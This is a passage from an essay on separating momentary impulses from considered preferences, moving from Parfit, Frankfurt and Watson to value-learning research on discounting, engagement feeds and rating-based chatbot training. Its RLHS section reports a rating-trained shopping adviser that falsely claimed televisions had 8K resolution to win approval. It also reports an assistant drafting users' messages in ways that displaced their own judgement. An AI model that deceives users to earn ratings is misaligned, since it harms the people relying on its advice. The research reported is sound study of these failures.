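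In a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injection gives no pleasure, but going without it for more than an hour would hurt. You have a lifetime's supply. Few people would think the drug had improved their lives by giving them a strong desire they could satisfy every day, and few would say they valued the injections.

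After two hours, the viewer may be closer to wanting the videos without enjoying them than she was after ten minutes, but her swipes would look the same. Experiments on rats' responses to tastes make it unsafe to assume that someone who keeps choosing a thing enjoys it, though they can't establish that wanting and liking separate in the same way when people watch videos.

Asking the viewer in the middle of a clip may not reveal whether she is enjoying it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) cites research on brain activity that may represent how a person currently feels and that tends to decrease when she turns to a demanding task. Trying hard to observe one's own pleasure might be such a task. If so, the viewer could be enjoying herself and still sincerely report that she feels nothing in particular.

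Sotala suggests, as a preliminary conjecture, that a value-learning system should aim mainly at what people like, because wanting without liking resembles an unwelcome compulsion. This works well for Parfit's drug but less well for Gosling's man, who neither craved nor enjoyed the visit, though it may have been the most important thing he did that week.

### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have some desire. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better, but has no wish to take it. He might even arrange beforehand to keep the drug out of his reach.

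People often want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition and illustrates it with two addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in. A log of doses would be the same for both men, but one hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it. He wants to be moved by his desire to abstain, so in Frankfurt's terms he identifies with that desire and takes the drug against his will. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which of them moves him.

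The viewer could be like either of them. She may have set the reminder because she wants her desire for sleep to determine what she does in the evening, or she may have had an early start that week and never thought about which of her desires she wants to act on. Frankfurt allows that adults are sometimes wantons about particular desires, and at half past twelve she may simply be following whichever desire is stronger.

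A second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires, may not show what a person values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone kept awake by a drunken reveller. He wants to yell out of the window, but he also wants not to act on that desire, because the reveller might throw rocks. His second-order desire is about protecting the window, so it doesn't show that he has rejected his wish for quiet or that he cares about being tolerant. David Lewis, who explained valuing in terms of second-order desires, required that a person have them for their own sake, and the encyclopedia questions how often people do.

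Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, raised a more basic objection. Second-order desires are still desires, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. It doesn't explain why that desire should count as what the person really wants. If its authority comes from a third-order desire, the same question arises about that one. Frankfurt's reply was that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires, after which no further question remains for her. Watson found this arbitrary. He argued that if commitment is what matters, a person can commit herself directly to a course of action, and the orders of desire are unnecessary. On this view, the viewer would ask herself whether to go to bed, and only occasionally which of her desires she would like to have.

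### Judgements about what is worth wanting

Watson proposes that valuing something involves thinking it good. He gives the example of a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees nothing good in the drowning, not even some small value that her love for the child outweighs. In other cases a person values what she desires, but desires it more strongly than its place among her values warrants.

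For Watson, a person's values are the aims and principles that she would say, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, make for a good and defensible life. He admits that few people have a worked-out plan of life, but thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles they would defend. A person's values also have to influence her conduct. If the viewer never felt any inclination to go to bed early, that would count against her claim to value sleep.

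Appetite need not conflict with value. People may want to eat because they are hungry, because they want to be healthy or because they enjoy meals, and Watson thinks valuing differs from desiring in these sources of the want, rather than in the thing wanted. Some things have value for people only because they have appetites. Most people, for example, would be sorry to lose their hunger permanently and live on tasteless capsules. Watson also cites a report that H. G. Wells considered sex and a world society the two great themes of his life.

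Watson specifies a cool moment because desires can temporarily affect judgement. Hunger, pain, craving and anger, which psychologists call visceral states, can change what a person thinks is worth doing as well as what she wants. At half past midnight, the viewer may honestly think one more clip is a good idea, and at breakfast she may regret having thought so. If a system asked for her considered view at night, it would get an answer that the videos had already influenced.

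Relying on what a person wants in a cool moment seems to give the right result for her, but it fails badly for Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim means stealing from his owner. He thinks it over, writes to the owner to say where Jim is, and feels better than he ever has. Then he remembers how kind Jim has been to him, tears up the letter, and accepts that he will go to hell for it.

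If Huck's values are the principles he would state on reflection, a system that served them would post the letter turning Jim in. Nearly every reader thinks Huck's sympathy is better than his principles. That is a judgement about what is valuable, and by itself it doesn't show what Huck values. But Huck cares about Jim, and he acts on this even though he condemns himself for it and believes he will go to hell. It is therefore hard to believe that his values consist only of his principles.

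A defender of Watson can answer that Huck's moment was not really cool, since he was frightened of hell and ashamed. Watson also recognises that upbringing can leave a person with attitudes she doesn't endorse. Someone may recoil from divorce, and even call it wicked, while seeing no justification for staying married, and Watson denies that she values staying married. Huck's case is not quite the same, because he sees no fault in the rules he learned. The defence would work if calmer or better-informed thinking would have changed his mind, but then his values depend on what he would think in other conditions rather than on anything he thinks now.

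*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises the related objection that Watson gives no criteria for telling whether a person's supposedly rational values are rational, and concludes that he has only moved Frankfurt's regress from desires to values. Watson's best answer is that a person can't step back from all her values at once. She can reject some only from the standpoint of others, so the questioning has to stop somewhere. This explains why she must have some standpoint, but it doesn't show that what she says when calm expresses that standpoint better than what she does on impulse.

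### Emotion and reflection as evidence

Sotala's account gives a reason to expect emotions to contain information about what people value. It borrows reinforcement learning's distinction between reward, which a learner receives, and value, which is the reward it can expect from a situation later on. A situation that isn't rewarding itself can still have high value because it tends to lead to rewarding ones. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has been rewarded, so that she comes to value those situations for their own sake. The brain records their value, at least in part, as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with thinking of something.

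On this view, Huck's warmth towards Jim reflects the dangers they have faced together and the kindness they have shown each other, while his principles come from a society that took slavery for granted. The feeling may well draw on more of Huck's own experience than the principles do.

The evidence for Sotala's account is suggestive. In one study he cites, the feelings that high-school students associated with health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in them. But this could also happen if the students had come to feel good about what they already did. Sotala also points out that feelings vary with circumstances, as a record of value should. For example, someone walking home alone at night may suddenly find a familiar street threatening.

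Feelings are fallible evidence of what people value, and reflection sometimes reveals where they are wrong. Sotala mentions people who are afraid of snakes and turn down invitations to the zoo. Some of them become anxious about any situation in which someone might invite them, and then about situations that might lead to those. He takes this as a sign that the brain passes value back from one situation to the ones before it, as a learning program does. People with this anxiety would also be glad to correct it.

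Reflection can also be mistaken. The choice-blindness experiments showed that people sincerely explain choices they never made, so the viewer's account of why sleep matters to her could be made up on the spot. Robison-Green (2021) argues in *Human Identity, Animal Identity, and Reflective Endorsement* that introspection does not reveal a person's authentic identity, and that what people endorse on reflection therefore lacks the built-in authority that philosophers such as Frankfurt have given it. Frankfurt (2005) himself later wrote that people who step back and look at themselves often end up ambivalent and unsure who they are.

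The influence of social approval can also be mistaken for reflection. One proposal in discussions of value learning is that a person values something if both it and the thought of herself doing it attract her. Someone who stays in bed after the alarm likes the warm pillow but dislikes the idea of being a person who lies in bed, so she desires the pillow without valuing it. The proposal fits ordinary speech quite well, but people learn from others which pictures of themselves to like. If her colleagues admire early risers, the thought of herself getting up early may attract her regardless of what she cares about. One could also say that she does value comfort, and that it conflicts with punctuality.

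### The same person a week earlier

The remaining distinction, between now and later, does not depend on assumptions about emotion or endorsement. Suppose watching until one gives the viewer 6 units of enjoyment tonight and reduces her enjoyment tomorrow by 10. She gives full weight to anything now and half weight to anything later. The table shows how much she values watching on a particular night, depending on when she considers it.

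| When she considers it | Enjoyment | Cost the next day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week ahead | ½ × 6 = 3 | ½ × 10 = 5 | −2 |
| On the night | 6 | ½ × 10 = 5 | +1 |

A person plans a week ahead to sleep on a particular night, but when the night comes she stays up to watch something. She has learned nothing new since making the plan, and she may have predicted all along that she would change her mind.

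Impatience alone doesn't produce this reversal. If she halved the weight of everything for each day of delay, watching would be worth $6 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 = +1$ on the night and $1/2^7$, still positive, a week beforehand. She would plan to watch and then do so. An app that recorded only her behaviour on the night could not distinguish this consistent person from the one whose preference reverses.

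In hyperbolic discounting, the weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. George Ainslie, who has long studied impulsive choice, traces its first demonstrations to the methods of the psychologists B. F. Skinner and Richard Herrnstein. In a simple version, something $D$ days away has a weight of $1/(1+D)$. Watching is then worth

$$\frac{6}{1+D} - \frac{10}{2+D}$$

when the night is $D$ days away. This is again +1 on the night, and about −0.36 a week before. The sign changes at $D = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the viewer would abandon her plan at around midday, long before she picked up the phone.

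The viewer's earlier plan may not reflect what she values. Suppose a father resolves every Monday to spend Saturday on work that would help him get promoted, and every Saturday he plays with his children instead. Playing brings him a benefit of 6 on the day and a loss of 10 later, so his figures and his reversal are the same as the viewer's. Yet he may value the time with his children far more than the promotion, which he might want mainly because his own father would have been impressed. Saturday could be the only day he acts on what he cares about. We can infer from the figures that his preferences are inconsistent over time, but not which of the two he would stand by.

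### Whether a rational chooser lies beneath the errors

Economists can deal with such reversals by treating the extra weight on the present as a mistake and removing it. If everything counts in full, watching is worth $6 - 10 = -4$. A system could take this as the viewer's true preference and explain her actual choices as that preference plus a bias.

However, the corrected figure of −4 does not match any preference she has ever had. A week ahead she expects a loss of 2, and on the night she sees a gain of 1. If she could install a lock on the app a week ahead, but doing so took immediate effort that she counted as a loss of 3, she would refuse, because she thinks the lock would save her only 2. A system that used the corrected figure would install it for her, because by that figure the lock would save her 4. On the night she would accept a loss of up to 1 to have it removed. The system would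 therefore have overruled both her plan and her impulse.

Critics of this approach in economics say it assumes an inner rational agent, with consistent preferences that biases distort. Psychology explains people's choices by attention, habit, feeling and the way a question is put. If these processes produce choices, there may be no such preferences underneath. Ainslie makes a similar point in work that develops a proposal he first made in 1975. He suggests that people sort pleasures into the impulsive and the rational because it is natural to think in pairs, and that the pleasures themselves may not divide this way.

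Defenders can reply that some mistakes are obvious without any theory of an inner agent. Sotala describes a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get only the two on the other tray, even though they understand the rule. An observer can see that they wanted more treats and chose badly, without imagining how a perfectly rational child would choose.

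They can also reply that the rational chooser is only a model, useful for predicting what people will be glad of later. If the viewer regularly regrets her late nights, keeps setting reminders and never regrets an early night, a model in which she prefers sleep explains this well. The reply is strong when the person herself provides the correction. It is much weaker for the figure of −4, because her regret supports the direction of the correction but not its size. And if someone has no settled view about how to weigh today against tomorrow, the economist has no basis for correcting her.

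### Which desires a person would mind losing

Watson's discussion contains a test that avoids most of these difficulties, which is whether a person feels a loss when a desire goes unsatisfied. Some desires give a person a reason only to get rid of them. Watson imagines a man who believes his sexual desires are the devil's work and sees nothing good in them, so tranquillisers or cold showers would do as well as satisfaction. This man abstains without feeling a loss, while another man who chooses celibacy does feel one because he thinks he is giving up something good.

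People would be content to lose some everyday desires but not others. A woman with an itchy nose doesn't care whether she scratches it or the itch goes away. But if she wants children, she will probably be horrified by the offer of a pill that would make her stop wanting them. Her wish for children may be just as emotional as the itch, and she may never have reflected on it much.

The test doesn't favour calm judgements over feelings, or later desires over present ones. The father would presumably refuse a treatment that left him indifferent to playing with his children, even though this desire defeats his plans every week. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would immediately accept one that removed his craving. For the viewer, the test is more informative than asking whether she values the videos. If a setting on her phone could remove the urge to watch, she might switch it on without regret.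 Or she might hesitate because those two hours are her only time to herself, in which case the system would have reason to look for another way to give her that time.

Huck's case shows the limits of asking people whether they would give up a desire. If someone had offered to cure his sympathy for Jim, he might have accepted while writing the letter to turn Jim in and refused a few minutes later. People also know which answers sound respectable, and some would give up a desire they care about because they are ashamed of it. A system would need to know how people answer on several occasions, including some when the desire is strong, and whether their actions match their answers. If a person's answers keep changing with their state, collecting more of them may show only that the person is divided.

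## How learning systems try to tell impulse from considered preference

The late-night viewer's plans, lapses, complaints and reminders are all evidence about her that a designer can use. Some researchers include temptation in their model of how people choose, so that an algorithm can attribute some choices to it. Others ask people directly what they want, or wait and ask them later. Each method requires someone to judge which of a person's conflicting attitudes to count as what she wants.

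### Two routes past a doughnut shop

For *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) wrote a program that infers a person's preferences together with her false beliefs and her weakness for whatever is close at hand. The people in their examples walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain, one near the starting point and the other beside the shortest path to the café.

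Alice takes the shortest path towards the café but turns off at the second doughnut shop and eats there. This is odd whichever food she prefers, because she could have kept walking to the café or gone to a nearer doughnut shop. Beth goes to the café by a longer route that avoids the second doughnut shop.

The program's choice model adds hyperbolic discounting to Boltzmann rationality, so a doughnut becomes much more tempting as a person gets close to it. The model also allows for two types of planner. A naive planner expects to weigh things later as she does now. A sophisticated planner knows that she will weigh them differently outside the doughnut shop, and takes this into account. The program then applies Bayes' rule:

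$$P(\theta \mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Here $a_{0:T}$ is the sequence of steps the person took, and $\theta$ is a full description of her: what she likes, what she believes, how steeply she discounts, how random her choices are and which type of planner she is.

From Alice's route, the program infers that she either chooses very randomly or plans naively. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she turned off on the way. Beth's detour also suggests a moderate preference for the café. If she cared little about it, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and if she cared about it a lot, she could have safely walked past the other doughnut shop.

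In a harder test, the same person eats doughnuts twice and takes the detour to the café once. A program that does not model temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' program gives a 0.59 probability that she prefers the café.

One detour can outweigh two doughnut visits, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a café-lover who struggles with temptation would produce each of the three episodes with probability 0.4. A doughnut-lover would produce each doughnut visit with probability 0.9, but the detour with probability only 0.05. The record then has a probability of $0.4^3 = 0.064$ for the café-lover and $0.9^2 \times 0.05 \approx 0.041$ for the doughnut-lover. If the two were equally likely at the start, the probability that she prefers the café is now $0.064/(0.064+0.041) \approx 0.61$. But if doughnut-lovers took pointless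 detours with probability 0.2, the same record would favour doughnuts. The conclusion therefore depends on how random the designer thinks people are. Evans and colleagues found the same dependence in their program, which assigned a higher probability to the café preference when they made very random choice less likely at the start.

Fifty people also saw the three episodes, and 54 per cent of them said that the person shown preferred the café. This figure isn't directly comparable with the program's 59 per cent, which is a degree of confidence rather than a share of people. The reported margin of error was 7 points, so opinion could have been evenly split. The result still suggests that many people don't simply take the most frequent choice to be the preferred one.

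In another experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the walker preferred the café and learned that she knew the area. They rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. When 71 other people wrote their own explanations of the routes without this background, temptation was less common than false belief or a simple preference. For example, Alice might not have known about the nearer shop, or Beth might have been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed.

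This method relies on onlookers' judgements of what a person prefers. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations, and they say that finding an alternative standard is a priority. The Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values* describes a project led by Evans that planned to compare an algorithm's inferences with people's judgements about their own preferences. To make that comparison for the viewer, a designer would have to choose between her judgement at half past twelve and her judgement at breakfast.

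The program's built-in definition of a preference is what a person would choose without discounting. The father who plans to work on Saturdays but plays with his children instead behaves much like Alice, so the program would infer that he probably prefers the work and gave in to temptation. If this was wrong, nothing in his behaviour would correct it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that modelling known biases may leave out important ones. They suggest treating many biases as the result of limited time and mental resources, which could explain errors that nobody has catalogued. But a system could not determine from this whether the father's Saturday was an error.

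### When more use means less benefit

A video app can measure how long a viewer stays. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what a platform can learn from this, even if it aims only to improve its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

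Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a far-sighted self. Each item she watches has an average value $\bar v$ to the far-sighted self and costs her $W$, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that the far-sighted self still wants more. There is also a probability $p$ that the item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's moreishness. If she uses the platform at all, the expected number of items she watches, $T$, and her expected net benefit, $S$, are

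$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term of each formula covers the items she wants to watch. The second covers those she watches after she has had enough, when she gets nothing from them and still loses $W$ each time. If the expected benefit is negative, the far-sighted self stays away altogether.

The table applies the model to the late-night viewer, with $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

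| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Clips she wants | Clips she watches | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| Even more moreish | 0.90 | 0.92 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both roughly double her viewing. The second also doubles her benefit, while the third removes nearly all of it, a difference that would be hard to detect from viewing data alone. With the fourth feed, she would expect to watch 21.5 clips for a net loss of 1.5 in benefit, so she deletes the app. The platform's data would show her viewing increase steadily and then stop without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit.

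Moreish content isn't always bad for a user, because a clip that appeals to her impulses may also be more worth watching. Viewing and benefit can then increase together up to a point, after which only viewing increases. Viewing can also be a poor guide to benefit when impulse plays no part, since a long series of mediocre episodes may hold her interest for more items than a few excellent films while doing her less good. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising use is close to the best policy when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

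To find out whether these conditions hold, a platform needs evidence from outside the viewing session. It could ask the viewer how many clips she wants to watch. If she says 10 and watches 19, the excess is 9, so $p/(1-p) = 9$ and $p = 0.9$. It could also check whether fewer people open the app each day as sessions get longer. Or it could offer breaks. A user who leaves at the first break was probably staying on impulse, and a rise in requests for breaks would suggest that the feed is getting harder to stop watching.

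In this model, the viewer's reminder would have worked like a break. She dismissed it and watched for two more hours, which is some evidence that her far-sighted self still wanted the videos. But she may have dismissed it as automatically as she swiped. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences depend on the designer's intuitions about how a break or an autoplay button affects people.

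The model assumes that the far-sighted self decides whether to open the app, so it treats a user's return as a kind of approval. That is doubtful for someone who opens it out of habit every night when she gets into bed. The model also treats the far-sighted self's preferences as the person's actual ones, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge is a perspective they have adopted. If the viewer needs two hours when nobody asks anything of her, some of the clips the model counts as worthless may be part of what she came for.

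### Asking people what they want to see

A platform could instead rank content by what users say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this with Twitter's ranking at the time, which was based on predictions of whether people would reply to a tweet, share it, linger on it or engage with it in other ways. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

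The comparison with followed accounts is useful because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. Even allowing for this, the algorithm selected tweets that expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies.

Users nevertheless liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So the conflict between what held people's attention and what they said they wanted was clearest in politics, and fairly small even there.

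Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed at about the same level. If these answers are considered preferences, they include a good deal of hostility towards the other side. However, each feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. Users might have chosen civil tweets from their opponents if more had been available.

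This method relies on users' own judgement, but it is unclear how reflective that judgement is. Participants each judged some twenty tweets in one sitting by answering "yes", "no" or "indifferent", and may have been tired by the end. They also answered questions about the anger and hostility in the tweets, which could have made them more likely to disapprove. Their answers were probably more deliberate than their scrolling, but they were still momentary reactions.

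### One score for every kind of preference

Developers who train chatbots on human ratings also ask people what they prefer, then reduce those preferences to a single score. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose raters had to consider whether its answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but whose training combined their feedback into one reward signal.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into a restaurant. One answer praises his plan, and the other warns that the rent alone would ruin him. Seventy of a hundred raters choose the praise because it is more pleasant to read. The other thirty choose the warning because they think it is wrong to mislead someone about his savings. A preference model that uses the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ will score the praise higher by $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$. The scores would be the same if the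 thirty had chosen the warning only because they disliked the word "delighted" in the other answer, since the model is trained on the raters' choices and not their reasons.

Comparisons also can't separate what a rater wants for herself from what she thinks is good for the public. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people writing freely often distinguish what an AI system should do by default from what it should do on request. They cite a proposal by Kirk and colleagues to let people adjust a model to their own taste within the limits of a community's values or rules. This would keep some deep commitments from being overridden by passing tastes, but the community would first have to decide which preferences are commitments and which are tastes.

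### Rating advice after the outcome

People usually rate a chatbot's answer before they find out whether its advice was any good. Their rating is therefore partly a prediction, which the chatbot can influence by making them too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that simulates what happens after the conversation and shows the evaluator the outcome before asking for a rating. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described a product, so exaggerating doesn't earn the chatbot a higher rating.

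Researchers trained small language models as shopping advisers, with a larger model standing in for the customers who rated them. The adviser could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The researchers scored each purchase at −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so paying 500 euros when a suitable product was available for 400 scored 0.8. Buying nothing scored 0. When they trained an adviser on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction increased steadily while this score fell below zero. In one example, the adviser falsely told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution she required.

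Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained models on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
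| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots nearly the same immediate ratings, although one of them led most people to make purchases they regretted. Their immediate ratings of that chatbot did not correlate significantly with how good their purchases were.

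The later rating was clearly better in this experiment because participants learned a relevant fact before giving it. A customer who needed 8K resolution was wrong to think she had it. The researchers had also given her the requirement, so nobody had to work out what she wanted. The viewer, by contrast, knew at half past twelve when the alarm would go off, and nobody has told her what a good evening must contain. Hindsight training would help if she had underestimated how tired she would be. If she had predicted it accurately and watched anyway, her mood would be different in the morning, but she would have learned very little.

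A designer who relies on hindsight also has to decide how long after a choice to measure what the person thinks of it. A viewer who stayed up late watching videos might resent the lost sleep the next morning, forget about it by lunch and remember one of the videos with pleasure a year later. The decision is easy when the person is judging a television's resolution, because the resolution will be the same next year.

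### Conversations that users approved of

Evidence from a working chatbot suggests that users can lose control over their own judgements while approving of the conversation at the time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They used software that summarises conversations without showing researchers the raw messages, and looked for conversations that could distort users' picture of reality, replace their value judgements with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values. By values they mean deeper guiding principles rather than shallow preferences about particular cases.

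Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Problems of all kinds were more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some of these, the assistant wrote complete romantic messages, including emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users kept asking what to say next and appeared to send the messages with few or no changes.

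Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of approving ratings than average. Training an assistant to earn such ratings could therefore make these conversations more common. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes chose the riskier answer.

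Some users later regretted sending messages that the assistant had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These remarks are close to what the viewer tells her colleague. But privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations, so they couldn't compare a user's rating with her view of it a month later. The users who approved may not be the ones who expressed regret. Regret that users never mentioned to the assistant would not appear in the data.

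For the same reason, the study mostly measures the potential for harm. A transcript can show that a user asked the assistant to decide whether her sister was a bad person, but it rarely shows her deeper principles, so researchers usually can't tell whether she departed from them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that adults sometimes have good reasons to defer to others, and that the approving ratings may partly express a lasting wish to do so. Someone who finds dating messages tedious might think it over for a week and still want the assistant to write them, in which case her approving rating would match her considered preference.

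### Asking for reasons

Another approach is to ask people what matters to them when they choose, rather than which option they prefer. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. If you are picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, you may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something you care about.

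In their method, a chatbot interviews people about how an AI system should respond to a particular request, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. It then summarizes what each person thinks is important to attend to. One participant considered whether the response would encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing another agenda, and another considered whether it would help her find people with more life experience. Participants then say which of two such values is wiser in that situation. The researchers combine these judgements into a "moral graph". Developers could use the graph to train a model, but the researchers leave that training to later work.

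A representative sample of 500 Americans tried the method on three deliberately divisive requests. About 89 per cent felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the resulting graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. The values ranked highest often came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, although nobody had marked them as experts.

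An interview like this might reveal something about the viewer that her swipes and ratings don't. If the chatbot asked what she attends to when an evening goes well, she might mention having time when nobody wants anything from her. A system could use that answer to suggest ways to protect an hour before bedtime. Li draws a related distinction between thin values, which come with little justification, and thick values, which include more of the reasons for them. Systems that rely on thin values risk adopting norms that arise from addiction or manipulation.

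However, Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants how an assistant should advise other people, so the trial doesn't show how well the method would identify what someone wants in her own life. Many participants also said they finished with a clearer idea of what was important to them. They may have discovered values they already had, or the interview may have helped to create those values, as an anchoring question can help to create the price someone says they would pay. Participants also reported feeling well represented immediately after a conversation with a chatbot. It would be stronger evidence if they still recognised themselves in their answers six months later.

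To judge one value wiser than another is also to say more than what one wants. When the viewer says that rest is a wiser concern than amusement, she may mean that she cares more about rest, or that anyone should. A system would have to ask which she means.

### When two answers disagree

Suppose the viewer rates her evening 5 out of 5 at 12:30 a.m. and 2 out of 5 at breakfast. A designer could ask her again on Sunday afternoon, when she is rested and not thinking about her phone. But she would then be in a third state of mind, and the designer would need a reason to trust that answer more than the other two. A brain scan has the same problem, because someone has to calibrate it against ratings or choices, which are what disagree. Further measurement can't settle which rating is right unless the designer has already decided what makes a rating right.

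Some evidence, such as the stability of her ratings, can still make one answer more credible. If she gives her late nights 2 out of 5 even on mornings when she could sleep in, tiredness doesn't explain the low rating. But if she just as reliably gives them 5 out of 5 while they are happening, the ratings show only that she is consistently divided.

If a user regrets staying up late to watch videos but never regrets going to bed early, a designer has some reason to favour sleep. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because after an early night she wakes without a headache and doesn't know which videos she missed.

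A willingness to commit in advance is harder to fake than regret, especially if the commitment requires giving something up. If the viewer pays two euros a month for a lock on the app and keeps it on when she could remove it, she is doing more than telling a colleague what he expects to hear. But a commitment can serve the wrong desire. The father might promise his manager to work every Saturday because he knows he would otherwise spend the day with his children.

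If the viewer's ratings, regrets and commitments all favour sleep, a system has fairly good reason to help her stop watching. Suppose instead that she complains every morning, but gets the lock for free and removes it within a week. Averaging her two ratings would give the evening 3.5, a score she has never given it. The system would probably learn more by asking her what she wants from those two hours.

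## What people would want if they were informed and calm

The late-night viewer is torn between videos and sleep, but a person can also be mistaken without being torn. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* describes a smoker who thinks cigarettes hardly affect his health. Suppose he wants them equally at all times of day and, on reflection, approves of wanting them. A system that separates impulses from considered preferences will find nothing to correct, even though he would not smoke if he knew how harmful cigarettes are.

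The main repair to the argument's fourth premise replaces a person's actual desires with the ones she would have under better conditions, such as being calm and fully informed. Philosophers call these idealised desires. On this view, the smoker's values depend on what he would want if he knew the effects of cigarettes.

De Font-Reaulx's formula for the value of an outcome gives the simplest way to work this out. To use invented figures, say that the pleasure of smoking is worth 5 to the man and a serious illness −100. He thinks that smoking adds 1 percentage point to his risk of the illness, but it really adds 20. Then

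$$V_{\text{believed}} = 5 + (-100)(0.01) = 4 \qquad\qquad V_{\text{informed}} = 5 + (-100)(0.20) = -15$$

The calculation corrects a probability without changing how much pleasure and illness matter to him. It is natural to say that he valued his health all along but was wrong about how to keep it.

Correcting beliefs about consequences is not always enough. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. To want it, he needs to know what it tastes like. In the formula, learning this changes $r$, which is what an outcome is worth in itself. It would be odd to say that he valued pineapple all along, so when better information changes $r$, the result may show what a person would come to value rather than what he already values.

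### Five ways to improve a person

Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one of them for itself, leaving morality aside, that option does more for her well-being. Later in the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick asked what a person would desire if she had a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual, of what getting it would be like.

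The philosophers Richard Brandt, Peter Railton, David Lewis and Michael Smith have since proposed more detailed versions, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed one for machines.

| Version | The improved person | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Has taken in the relevant facts vividly | The desires she still has after this exposure |
| Railton | Is fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances, and makes no mistakes in reasoning about means | What she would want her actual self to want |
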